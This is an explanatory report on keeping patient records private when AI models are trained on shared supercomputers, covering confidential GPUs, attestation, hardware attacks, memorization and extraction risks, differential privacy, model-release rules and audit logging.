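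The signature depends on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU during manufacture and that software on the host cannot read, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. When the GPU starts, it creates a separate key for signing reports and certifies that key with a built-in one. The software that requests a report includes a fresh random number in its request, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. The software also checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, as Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues explain in *EnclaveX* (2026).

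A valid attestation report shows which software started, but somebody has to decide whether that software is safe. If an approved training program has a bug that copies records into a public folder, the attestation will still pass.

### How the owners release their keys

Suppose a company lets the hospital fine-tune an unreleased medical model, meaning train it a little further on the hospital's records, using a university's GPU server. The company doesn't want anyone to copy its weights. The hospital doesn't want the company or the university to read its records, and the university cannot be sure that the job is harmless. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this three-way distrust and a procedure for releasing the company's decryption key. The hospital could use the same procedure for its records:

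1. The company encrypts the weights, and the hospital encrypts the records. Both put the encrypted files on the university's storage and keep the keys on servers they control.
2. The university starts the protected virtual machine, and the processor measures its software.
3. A program inside the virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to each owner's key server.
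4. Each key server has a verification service check the signatures and compare the fingerprints with approved values. That service may pass part of the check to Intel or NVIDIA.
5. If everything matches, each key server issues a token, which the virtual machine uses to request the decryption key.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and records inside protected memory and starts training.

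If the university has altered the software, the fingerprints do not match, so the owners withhold their keys and the university cannot read the files.

NVIDIA designed its version mainly for running a finished model at a customer's site. NVIDIA says the model's provider keeps control of the weights and source code, while the customer decides what data go in, where the outputs go and what the logs retain. Control is harder to divide with fine-tuning, because the new model contains the company's weights and may have memorized details about patients. The company and the hospital would have to agree beforehand who may receive the new model, and build that rule into the program whose fingerprint they both check.

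NVIDIA acknowledges other gaps in the protection. The university can refuse to run the job or stop it halfway, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in the application. The application must encrypt its own network connections and any data it stores outside the virtual machine.

Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the container software that FRIDGE uses, can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and act there with full rights. Encrypted memory does not prevent this because the administrator is working inside the virtual machine. Their system, EnclaveX, measures the AI program as well as the virtual machine and gives the decryption keys only to that program. It also turns off the functions that would let an administrator dump the program's memory. They found that these additions caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the hardware protection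 itself.

### From one GPU to many

GPUs do most of the computing in AI, so they need protection as well as the main processor. A GPU cannot directly read the encrypted memory of a protected virtual machine. Instead, the main processor encrypts each batch of data again and copies it to a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it from there. Results return the same way. The data are unencrypted inside the GPU, where the data's owner relies on the chip to block requests from outside.

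Large models need several GPUs that constantly exchange partial results. According to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), NVIDIA's Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) can protect eight GPUs as a group but doesn't encrypt the traffic between them. The newer Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300) does encrypt it, which makes Blackwell a better choice for a hospital worried about someone tapping the connections.

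Eight GPUs are enough to fine-tune many models, but large training runs use hundreds or thousands spread across many servers. Normally a network card moves data straight into a GPU's memory. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this, so data sent between GPUs in different servers must pass through the main processor in each server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this detour but does not measure how much it slows transfers. In Verma and Drean's tests, protected mode cut the fastest ordinary route between a main processor and a B300 to about a fifth of its normal speed, so the slowdown could be substantial for a training run that sends a lot of data between servers.

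Manufacturers are working on the problem in two ways. A standard called TDISP would remove the need for the bounce buffer by letting a protected virtual machine connect directly to a GPU or network card, with the hardware encrypting the traffic. NVIDIA is also extending protection to larger groups of chips. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system treats 72 GPUs and 36 main processors as one protected domain, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Attestation is more complicated at that size because the owner has to check dozens of chips and the switches between them as one system. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) listed this among the challenges.

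### What the protection costs

The GPU calculates at almost full speed in protected mode. Most of the delay comes from communication, including the commands that tell the GPU what to do next. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer on a single B200. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, the computer issued about 185 commands for each step of generating text:

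185 commands × 12 microseconds = about 2.2 milliseconds

The measured step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, so the extra time per command accounts for nearly all of the 2.28-millisecond increase. Programmers can reduce the delay by recording a sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the protected run from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal duration.

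This is why measurements of inference, the use of a finished model, vary so much:

- On one B200, Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% of its throughput with unmodified software. With patched software, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% in most tests. A 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200s lost about 3% (Asad and Grunseid).
- On B300s, a 397-billion-parameter model lost between 1.0% and 7.5%, according to NVIDIA.
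- On one H200, Llama 3.1 8B had a throughput overhead of 35% to 63%, with the largest overhead when the GPU handled one request at a time (Schambach and colleagues).
- On one H100 that repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory, throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, as Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). Loading a model moves all its weights through the encrypted connection.

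Training is more relevant to the hospital team. Verma and Drean reported lost throughput, so the table converts all the results to extra time. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes only a small set of added weights.

| Hardware | Training job | Extra time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 43-billion-parameter model that uses part of its network at a time | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
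| 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | Same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% | Verma and Drean |

At these rates, a 24-hour run would take about 27 to 35 hours. The extra 3 to 11 hours are far more than the time needed to reboot the nodes before and after the job. LoRA slows down the most because the GPUs do less calculation in each step, while much of the communication stays the same. A hospital that chose LoRA to save money would therefore lose a larger share of its computer time than one that retrained the whole model.

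Both pairs of authors work for companies that sell protected computing, Confidential.ai and Tinfoil, so they have a reason to present the overhead as manageable. Their training results still differ widely. Because they used different models, chips and software, and Verma and Drean ran each training test only once per mode, the table shows a range of results but can't be used to rank the hardware.

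Older figures were far worse. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protecting several GPUs in one virtual machine, so they wrote their own encryption routines to imitate the process. Each time *n* GPUs combine their updates, the method requires 4 × (*n* − 1) encryption and authentication operations. GPT-2-XL combines updates 142 times per training step:

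4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704 operations

Sending fewer, larger batches cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold. On real Blackwell hardware, encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduces its bandwidth by only about 10% to 18%, so the 2025 estimates no longer apply to teams with new equipment.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a small device between a server's memory and its main board and watched the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for such a setup (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The attack also required control of the server's operating system.

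TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data written to the same address produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognize repeated values and eventually work out a secret. The researchers used this to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. With such a key, they could sign a false report that any computer was running protected software. They could also present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own while running AI jobs without protection. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

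The attack therefore compromised both the secrecy of the data and the evidence that owners rely on before releasing their keys. A forged report is especially dangerous because the attacker doesn't need to touch the university's server. He can extract a key from his own server, impersonate a protected machine and wait for the hospital to send its decryption key.

Two related attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no mitigations. Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. An earlier Intel design for personal computers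 resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic for now.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's physical security and only wants protection from hackers and from staff who might snoop through software. It is of little use to an owner who distrusts the operator, because the operator has the keys to the building, controls the operating system and can open a server under the pretext of repairing it. International inspectors would have the same problem with a host government.

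Some descriptions of the technology do not account for this limit. Schambach and colleagues assume that attackers can probe their system's memory, but they exclude side channels, the indirect clues that TEE.fail collected by probing memory, from the attacks they consider. Asad and Grunseid say Intel's protection detects when someone replays old memory contents, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel and AMD dropped replay protection when they moved the technology to servers.

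Owners can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from particular processors they know are in a secure building. This would stop a thief who uses his own server, but not a dishonest member of the university's staff. The university could also make sure nobody who controls the operating system can enter the machine room alone. TEE.fail needed both control of the operating system and physical access to the machine, so two people would probably have to cooperate.

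Separating those duties would not stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reported a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Frontier uses a customized processor from the same generation, AMD's third for servers, but it is unclear whether the attack would work on it.

### Leaving the data at home, or never decrypting them

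In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records, so the operator never receives them. Each hospital sends only the changes to the model's weights to a central server, which combines them and returns the new model for the next round. OpenMined supports this through the NAIRR pilot with its Syft software.

Sending the model back and forth takes time. Suppose ten hospitals train an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 rounds, storing each weight in two bytes. These figures are assumptions for illustration. The model takes up 16 gigabytes, so each hospital downloads and uploads 32 gigabytes per round:

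32 gigabytes × 10 hospitals × 200 rounds = 64,000 gigabytes

Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, each hospital's transfers would take about four minutes per round, or roughly 14 hours in total. Sending only LoRA's small set of weights would take a fraction of that time.

The larger drawback is that every hospital needs enough GPUs to train the model, and the hospital team applied for supercomputer time because its own servers were too small. The changes to the model that each hospital sends may also reveal something about its patients. Because every hospital receives a working copy of the model, ordinary federated learning does not suit a company that wants to keep its weights secret.

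Homomorphic encryption instead lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, which only the holder of the key can read. Someone watching the server's memory would learn nothing useful, because the server never decrypts the records. The protection comes from mathematics, so it does not depend on the operator's honesty or the chip's quality.

Homomorphic encryption commonly slows computation by a factor of a thousand or more, though the slowdown varies with the calculation and the hardware. At a thousandfold slowdown, a 24-hour training run would take almost three years. The method is more practical for small calculations, such as adding up the changes from several hospitals without showing the central server any one hospital's contribution. Of these methods, only a trusted execution environment can train a large model on a shared machine in a reasonable time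 while hiding the records from the administrator.

### Which public machines have the hardware

Each Frontier node has one third-generation AMD EPYC processor and four AMD MI250X GPUs, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That generation of processor introduced attestation for protected virtual machines, but trusted connections to devices such as GPUs came two generations later, according to AMD. Frontier might therefore be able to protect a job that runs only on its main processors, but there is no public sign that it can protect work on its GPUs, where nearly all the training would happen.

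The table compares Frontier with other machines that researchers use or expect to use.

| Machine | AI hardware | Prospects for hiding GPU work from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, United States | AMD MI250X | No trusted connection between processor and GPU |
| Discovery, United States (planned) | AMD MI430X | Newer processors; no public confirmation of a protected mode |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | NVIDIA GH200 | Not among the GPUs NVIDIA has validated for protected containers |
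| Dawn, Britain | Intel GPUs | Cannot use NVIDIA's system; no public sign of an equivalent |
| Colossus, Norway | 12 GPUs, including four NVIDIA H200s | H200 is on NVIDIA's list; no public sign that the service uses the feature |

Oak Ridge's next large machine, Discovery, will use AMD's upcoming Venice processors, according to the industry analyst Jon Peddie. Suitable chips would not be enough, because supercomputers usually run jobs directly on each node's operating system, whereas the current protections enclose a virtual machine. Oak Ridge would also have to change how it starts protected jobs and give data owners a way to check every node's attestation before they release a key.

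Lost speed is also a bigger obstacle on a supercomputer than on a small cluster. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) notes that users of shared supercomputers may want this protection, but any loss of computing power is extremely costly. If protection made every job take 13% longer, a center would need about 13% more nodes to do the same work. It would need far fewer extra nodes if it offered protection only to projects that need it.

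*Beyond Pre-Training* describes a plan by the Swiss center CSCS to host patients' data without seeing them. Hospitals would run all the software on CSCS's isolated computers. The plan requires that CSCS have no access to data "at rest or in transit", meaning on disks or on the network, but does not mention data in use. Without a trusted execution environment, whoever controls the underlying machine could still read its memory during a job.

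For now, a team that needs protected GPUs will probably find them more easily in a commercial cloud. Lee and colleagues report that Azure offers virtual machines with protected NVIDIA GPUs, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that Google Cloud offers them with H100s. Microsoft's cloud credits for the NAIRR pilot could pay for an Azure machine of this kind if their terms allow it.

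## Checking results and trained models before they leave

Encrypted memory can hide patients' records from an administrator during a job, but the hospital team will want to export results afterward, such as tables for a paper and the trained model. Output checking is the review of these results before they leave the enclave. According to DARE UK, staff in British trusted research environments check every file before researchers can export it. They have well-established methods for checking tables but far less experience with models.

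### Checking tables of statistics

A checker first looks at how many people each number describes. Many data owners set a minimum, often 5 or 10, and hold back any table with a smaller count. If a table shows that one man over 90 in a small town has HIV, his neighbors can probably work out who he is. If the checker blanks only that cell and the table also gives the total, a reader can recover the count by subtracting the other cells, so the checker has to blank a second cell or merge two age groups.

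Some statistics need closer checking. A maximum is one person's value, and an average can nearly reveal one patient's hospital bill if that bill makes up most of the total.

Two tables that are each safe to release can also reveal protected information when compared, a problem called differencing. Suppose a clinic has 240 patients and the minimum count is 10. One paper reports on all the patients, and a later one reports only on those under 90. If fewer than 10 patients are 90 or older, a reader can subtract one table from the other to get figures for that small group.

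| | All patients | Patients under 90 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With HIV | 31 | 30 | 1 |
| Without HIV | 209 | 209 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 239 | 1 |

Every published number is at least 30, so both tables pass. But subtracting one from the other shows that the clinic has only one patient aged 90 or over and that this patient has HIV, which reveals the diagnosis to anyone who knows a patient of that age there.

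The checker can catch this only by comparing the new table with earlier ones, which is manageable within one project but hard if another team published the first table two years ago. Enclaves therefore rely on trained staff who ask what the researchers have already released and why they need another, nearly identical table. SACRO, a British project, built software that applies the routine rules as researchers produce their results but leaves the final decision to a person. These checks cover disclosures about people, not findings that would be dangerous to publish.

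### Why a trained model is harder to check

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. A reviewer who opened the file would see only numbers. Suppose the hospital team has 5,000 patients with 20 kilobytes of text each:

5,000 patients × 20 kilobytes = 100 megabytes

All the records together would take up less than 1% of the model file, and a dishonest researcher could hide them there. Overwriting only the last bit of each weight would provide 875 megabytes of storage and probably have little effect on the model's answers. If the researcher encrypted the records first, the altered bits would look random.

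An honest team can also leak records if its model memorizes them. A model has memorized a training example if it retains enough of it to reproduce specific details, as opposed to general patterns. Outsiders can exploit this in two main ways. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to produce content from the training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has somebody's record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. If the team trained its model only on patients with HIV, confirming that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

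Memorization is especially hard to recognize in medicine because a good model should predict a patient's illnesses. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, give two examples from a model trained on hospital records. In one, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is sound medical reasoning. In the other, the prompt revealed little about a 48-year-old beyond a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. They flagged the second case for further investigation, but even that case is ambiguous because heavy drinkers fall more often than other people.

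### What recent experiments recovered

The most worrying result for hospitals is that a model fine-tuned on patient records can reproduce identifying information from them. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a Yale study that fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 inpatient records to diagnose diseases. Fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. When the researchers prompted the model with parts of the training records, its 10,000 responses contained 3,192 pieces of identifying information that matched the source records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to doctors rather than patients.

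Li and colleagues left identifying details in the records to measure how much the model would retain. A hospital would normally remove them first, which should prevent many of these leaks. But when the researchers read 200 responses that overlapped with the records, they found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use.

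How much an attacker already knows makes a large difference. The share of the model's responses that copied at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the records rose from 2.3% with a 50-token prompt to 28.2% with a 500-token prompt. The model produced such matches in 7.2% of cases even before fine-tuning, so some of the copying was probably standard medical phrasing.

A team can't avoid memorization just by choosing when to stop training. In a related model, copying had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

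In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues at Imperial College London found much weaker leakage. They trained a small model of 49.5 million parameters on the coded medical histories of 228,508 patients. To separate memorization from good prediction, they trained a second copy after giving each patient a random label, A or B. Nothing in a medical history predicts the label, so a model can recover it only by memorizing the patient.

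A recovery score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others. A model deliberately overtrained on just 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorization.

They also tested whether the original model would reveal a diagnosis of depression. They prompted it with just enough of the start of each patient's history to distinguish it from every other history in the training data. The model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for patients in the training data and 16.8% for other patients, so the test found no sign that it had memorized the diagnoses.

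The hospital team should pay more attention to the Yale result than to Imperial's, because Yale's model is about the same size as the hospital's and was trained on even fewer patients. Imperial's model was trained on far more patients, has far fewer weights, and used histories made of medical codes instead of free text.

A leaked genome is a particular concern because the patient cannot change it and it also reveals information about relatives. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) planted random sequences of 64 DNA letters among 1,000 training sequences, then tested whether each model could complete a planted sequence from its beginning. Evo, a 7-billion-parameter model, recovered every planted sequence in all three tests that used real DNA, even those that appeared only once in the training data. DNABERT-2, a much smaller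 model of a different design, recovered about 12% to 15%.

Evo leaked this much even though the researchers used LoRA, so choosing LoRA to save computing time does not ensure privacy. The real DNA came from *E. coli*, yeast and a standard benchmark, so the experiment does not show how much a model would leak about a group of patients.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*:

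P[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

A small epsilon (ε) means the procedure produces nearly the same range of models with or without the patient's data. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient is in the data, which is odds of 1 to 1. With epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.718:

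2.718 ÷ (1 + 2.718) = about 73%

An attacker's confidence can therefore rise from 50% to at most about 73%, regardless of the attacker's skill or other knowledge. The table gives the corresponding limit for other values of epsilon.

| Epsilon | Ceiling if the guess starts at 50% | Ceiling if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 16 | Over 99.9999% | 99.999% |

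Real attacks may do much worse than these ceilings. But at epsilon = 8, the mathematics alone offers a patient little reassurance.

Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning general facts. If the records show that smokers often develop a certain disease, the model may reveal something about a smoker who was never in the data.

The usual training method works in three steps:

1. For each example in a batch, compute how it would change the weights, and shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
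2. Add up the changes and add random noise.
3. Update the weights with the noisy total.

No single example can then move the model very far, and the noise hides what each one contributes. Large batches help because the useful signal grows with the number of examples while the noise stays the same.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained with an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The average patient's history in Imperial's dataset is 1,269 tokens, which would take up more than one sequence. If a patient's history is split across two sequences, epsilon doubles to 4, and the highest probability that a guess starting at 50% can reach rises from 88% to 98%. A hospital should therefore ask for a guarantee that covers each patient's whole record.

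### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

When it came out in September 2025, VaultGemma was the largest openly released language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues tested it on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorization, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with.

However, the model is much less capable. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 39.1%, compared with 61.0% for Gemma 3. Part of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design. Sinha and colleagues say private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

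They also used 2,048 chips and batches of about 518,000 sequences. A hospital with 5,000 patients could not fill one such batch with different patients, so it would more likely start with an existing model and apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. This protects the hospital's patients but not anyone whose data the original model had memorized.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measures how fine-tuning with differential privacy affects factual accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data predate 2021, on newer Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles on the same topics and measured the percentage of its claims that the original articles supported.

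| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Epsilon = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Epsilon = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At epsilon = 8, the model was no more accurate about AI than if it had never seen the new articles. It also made up false claims instead of leaving out what it hadn't learned. Some of the differences were small, and the drop at epsilon = 16 was not statistically significant for the AI articles. People who checked a sample of claims also rated the private model as less accurate.

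These results are discouraging for research on rare diseases. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. A rare complication may appear in only two or three patients' records, and the noise that hides those patients would probably also hide the complication. Common measures of model quality may not reveal the problem, because in the science tests the private models often predicted the text better than the ordinary model while getting more facts wrong.

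### NIH's rule on generative models

The NIH restricts the release of models trained on its controlled-access human genomes, regardless of how the researchers trained them. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies a generative model and its weights as data derived from the genomes. Researchers may train such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they must delete it when the project closes.

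The hospital team therefore cannot publish its finished model if it adds genomes from dbGaP to the training data, but it can keep using the model by renewing the project. The notice has no separate rule for models that only classify patients, for example as high or low risk.

In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH described the restrictions as a temporary pause, asked how to prevent leaks, and promised guidance on sharing and keeping models. The comment period closed in July 2025, but NIH does not appear to have issued the guidance.

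The pause is simple to enforce and does not rely on tests that might miss a leak. But it treats all generative models alike. A team that trained with a strong privacy guarantee faces the same restrictions as one whose model reproduces its training data, so the rule gives researchers no incentive to give up accuracy for privacy. Deleting models also makes published results harder for others to check. AMIA has asked NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments.

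### British guidance on releasing models

British guidance lets a model leave if it passes suitable checks. GRAIMATTER, a project funded by DARE UK, produced recommendations for trusted research environments that support AI. Its researchers had earlier interviewed staff at 14 British and six foreign environments and found that none had mature processes for checking models. They recommended the following steps for a model that researchers want to export:

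1. Before training, the researchers and the environment's staff agree on how to control the risk, and the data owner approves the plan.
2. Staff set aside some records that the researchers never receive.
3. After training, staff simulate attacks on the model. For example, they test whether they can tell patients in the training data from those they set aside.
4. Staff read the training code for signs that somebody has hidden data, and check that the model is much smaller than the training data.
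5. Staff refuse to release a model that exceeds the level of risk the data owner accepted.

The size check works for a small model trained on a large database, but the hospital team's model would always fail it because it is 140 times the size of the patients' records. Exporting only LoRA's added weights would make the export smaller, but if there are 35 million of them at two bytes each, they would still take up 70 megabytes.

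Some simpler models store patients' records by design. A nearest-neighbor model, for example, predicts by finding the most similar patients in its training data. For these models and for large neural networks, GRAIMATTER recommends extra protection such as differential privacy or training on grouped data.

SACRO's software can run some of these attacks automatically, but interpreting the results takes expertise. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls disclosure checking of models "very much a specialist activity". GRAIMATTER proposed a shared group of experts so that each environment would not have to hire its own.

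A newer framework, RELEASE-AI, covers the whole project. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues) sets out 28 practices across six phases, assigns each to someone such as the researcher or the output checker, and ranks it as something that person must, should or could do. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data could be, so an environment with few specialists could assign them to the riskiest models.

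Passing a simulated attack test shows only that one attack failed, so data owners may put too much faith in these tests. At workshops described in Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development*, they felt that the tests gave adequate assurance for releasing a model. Extraction attacks on DNABERT-2 mostly failed, yet Nemecek and colleagues found that the model's confidence was clearly higher on its training data than on new sequences. Stibbe and colleagues likewise found no leak of depression diagnoses, but they did find weak memorization of random labels.

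The risk may be smaller than laboratory results suggest. GRAIMATTER's researchers reviewed the literature in 2022 and found no example of a real data breach through a trained model. UK Biobank's known leaks came from people copying or publishing the data directly.

### Keeping the model inside and answering queries

The hospital team could also leave the model in a secure environment and let outsiders send it questions. Nobody outside would receive the weights, so any records hidden or encrypted in the file would stay inside the environment. The operator could limit who asks and how often, and could shut down the service if somebody discovered a leak. According to GRAIMATTER, limits enforced by a secure web service are much harder to defeat than similar limits built into software the user controls.

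NIH already allows something similar for imputation, which fills in the parts of a person's genome that a cheaper test did not measure. Researchers upload partial genomes to the TOPMed Imputation Server, which compares them with controlled-access genomes and returns an encrypted result. The server deletes the data after seven days and has defenses against certain attacks. In its December 2025 draft, NIH sought comments on letting approved users run such servers if they meet security conditions and NIH or another federal agency funds or operates the servers. A language model is harder to protect than an imputation server because users can ask it almost anything.

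Queries alone can recover training data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 short pieces of DNA and asked it to continue each one up to 30 times. They treated close agreement among several continuations as a sign of memorization. Of the 888 groups of similar continuations they found, 85 matched at least 500 letters of the training data. The attack used only the DNA that the model produced, so hiding the model's confidence scores would not have stopped it.

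Much of that apparent leakage may instead reflect the long stretches of DNA that related organisms share. When Mao and colleagues kept only results that matched a single training record, 22 remained, and only four passed their strictest check for related sequences. The DNA came from bacterial plasmids and viruses that infect bacteria, so the experiment provides little evidence of how easily someone could recover a patient's genome.

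Limits on queries would slow this kind of attack. A standard run aimed for 9,000 continuations, which would take 90 days at 100 queries a day. Limits would do less against an ex-spouse or employer who already has part of a patient's record and needs to ask only a few questions. Tonekaboni and colleagues measured how well their model predicted infectious diseases that carry a stigma, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.548 when given only basic details such as age and sex, and 0.742 when given the first 50 codes in a patient's record. Some of that improvement is ordinary medical prediction, though that distinction may not matter to a patient whose diagnosis is correctly predicted.

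A query service also needs a permanent host. CITADEL is a poor fit because its nodes have no internet connection and run jobs from a queue. If the team used dbGaP genomes, it would have to keep renewing its NIH project to retain the model. It is unclear from NIH's notice whether letting outsiders query the model counts as sharing it.

Staff review tables before they leave, but they could not review every answer. They could filter out names and dates automatically, but the Yale team's software missed some. An attack may also consist of thousands of questions that each look harmless, so the operator would need to record who asked what and look for patterns across users.

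## Audit logs and what they can prove

An audit log records who did what on a system and when. Enclaves log many things, from logins to electricity use, mostly so that someone can reconstruct events after a problem. Suppose 900 patient files leave the hospital team's enclave. Investigators will want to know whose account was used to transfer them, whether the transfer was allowed, and whether anybody has edited the evidence since.

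### What each record shows

Investigators usually have to combine several records, matching them by time and username.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Which account connected, when and from which address | Who was at the keyboard |
| File access | Which files an account opened, changed or deleted | What the person did with the contents |
| Transfers | When files moved, how large they were and where they went | What an encrypted file contained |
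| Scheduler entries | Who submitted a job, when it ran and on how many nodes | What the program computed |
| GPU counters | How hard each GPU worked and how much data it moved | Which model or dataset it was working on |
| Power | How much electricity a node or rack drew from moment to moment | Which of several programs drew it |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data and how much | The contents, if encrypted |
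| Administrator actions | Commands run with full rights, and changes to accounts and permissions | Anything done while logging was off |

Each CITADEL username is tied to one project, which should make the matching easier, and the separate queue and transfer nodes leave investigators fewer places to search. OLCF's guide does not specify what Oak Ridge logs or how long it keeps the records.

### What the rules require

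SP 800-171 sets the basic requirements for universities that hold NIH's controlled-access data. NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024) requires them to record each logged event's type, time, location, source and outcome, and the people or things involved. Staff must review the logs for unusual activity, compare logs from different systems, and receive an alert if logging fails.

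The university has to protect its logs from unauthorized reading, changes and deletion. Only some of its administrators may manage them. NIST warns that an administrator who is the subject of an audit could stop the logging or alter the records.

Each organization decides which events to log and how often its staff review the logs. The standard sets no minimum retention period beyond the organization's own policy. Because logging every file access can slow the system, NIST accepts that an organization might do so only in certain circumstances. One compliant enclave could therefore record every opened file and review the log daily, while another records little more than logins and administrators' commands and reviews them every few months. If NAIRR Secure gets the common controls that the Task Force proposed, they could set the same rules for logging, retention and review across all its enclaves.

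Supercomputers produce so many log entries that logging can slow research. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), the public draft of SP 800-234, suggests removing duplicate entries and recording fewer kinds of events where the risk is tolerable. It recommends the most detailed logging in the management zone, followed by the access zone, and the least detailed on storage and compute nodes. This order makes sense for catching an intruder who wants control of the machine, but investigators who want to know what a training job did will find the least detailed records on the nodes where it ran. Some of those nodes have no disks, so they cannot store their own entries if the central logging service fails.

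NIH's rules are more specific for its repositories than for the researchers who download from them. NIH expects repositories to log logins, access requests, downloads, uploads and deletions. For each entry, it lists 24 fields to record where they apply, including the user's name, institution and country, the study, and the number of bytes transferred.

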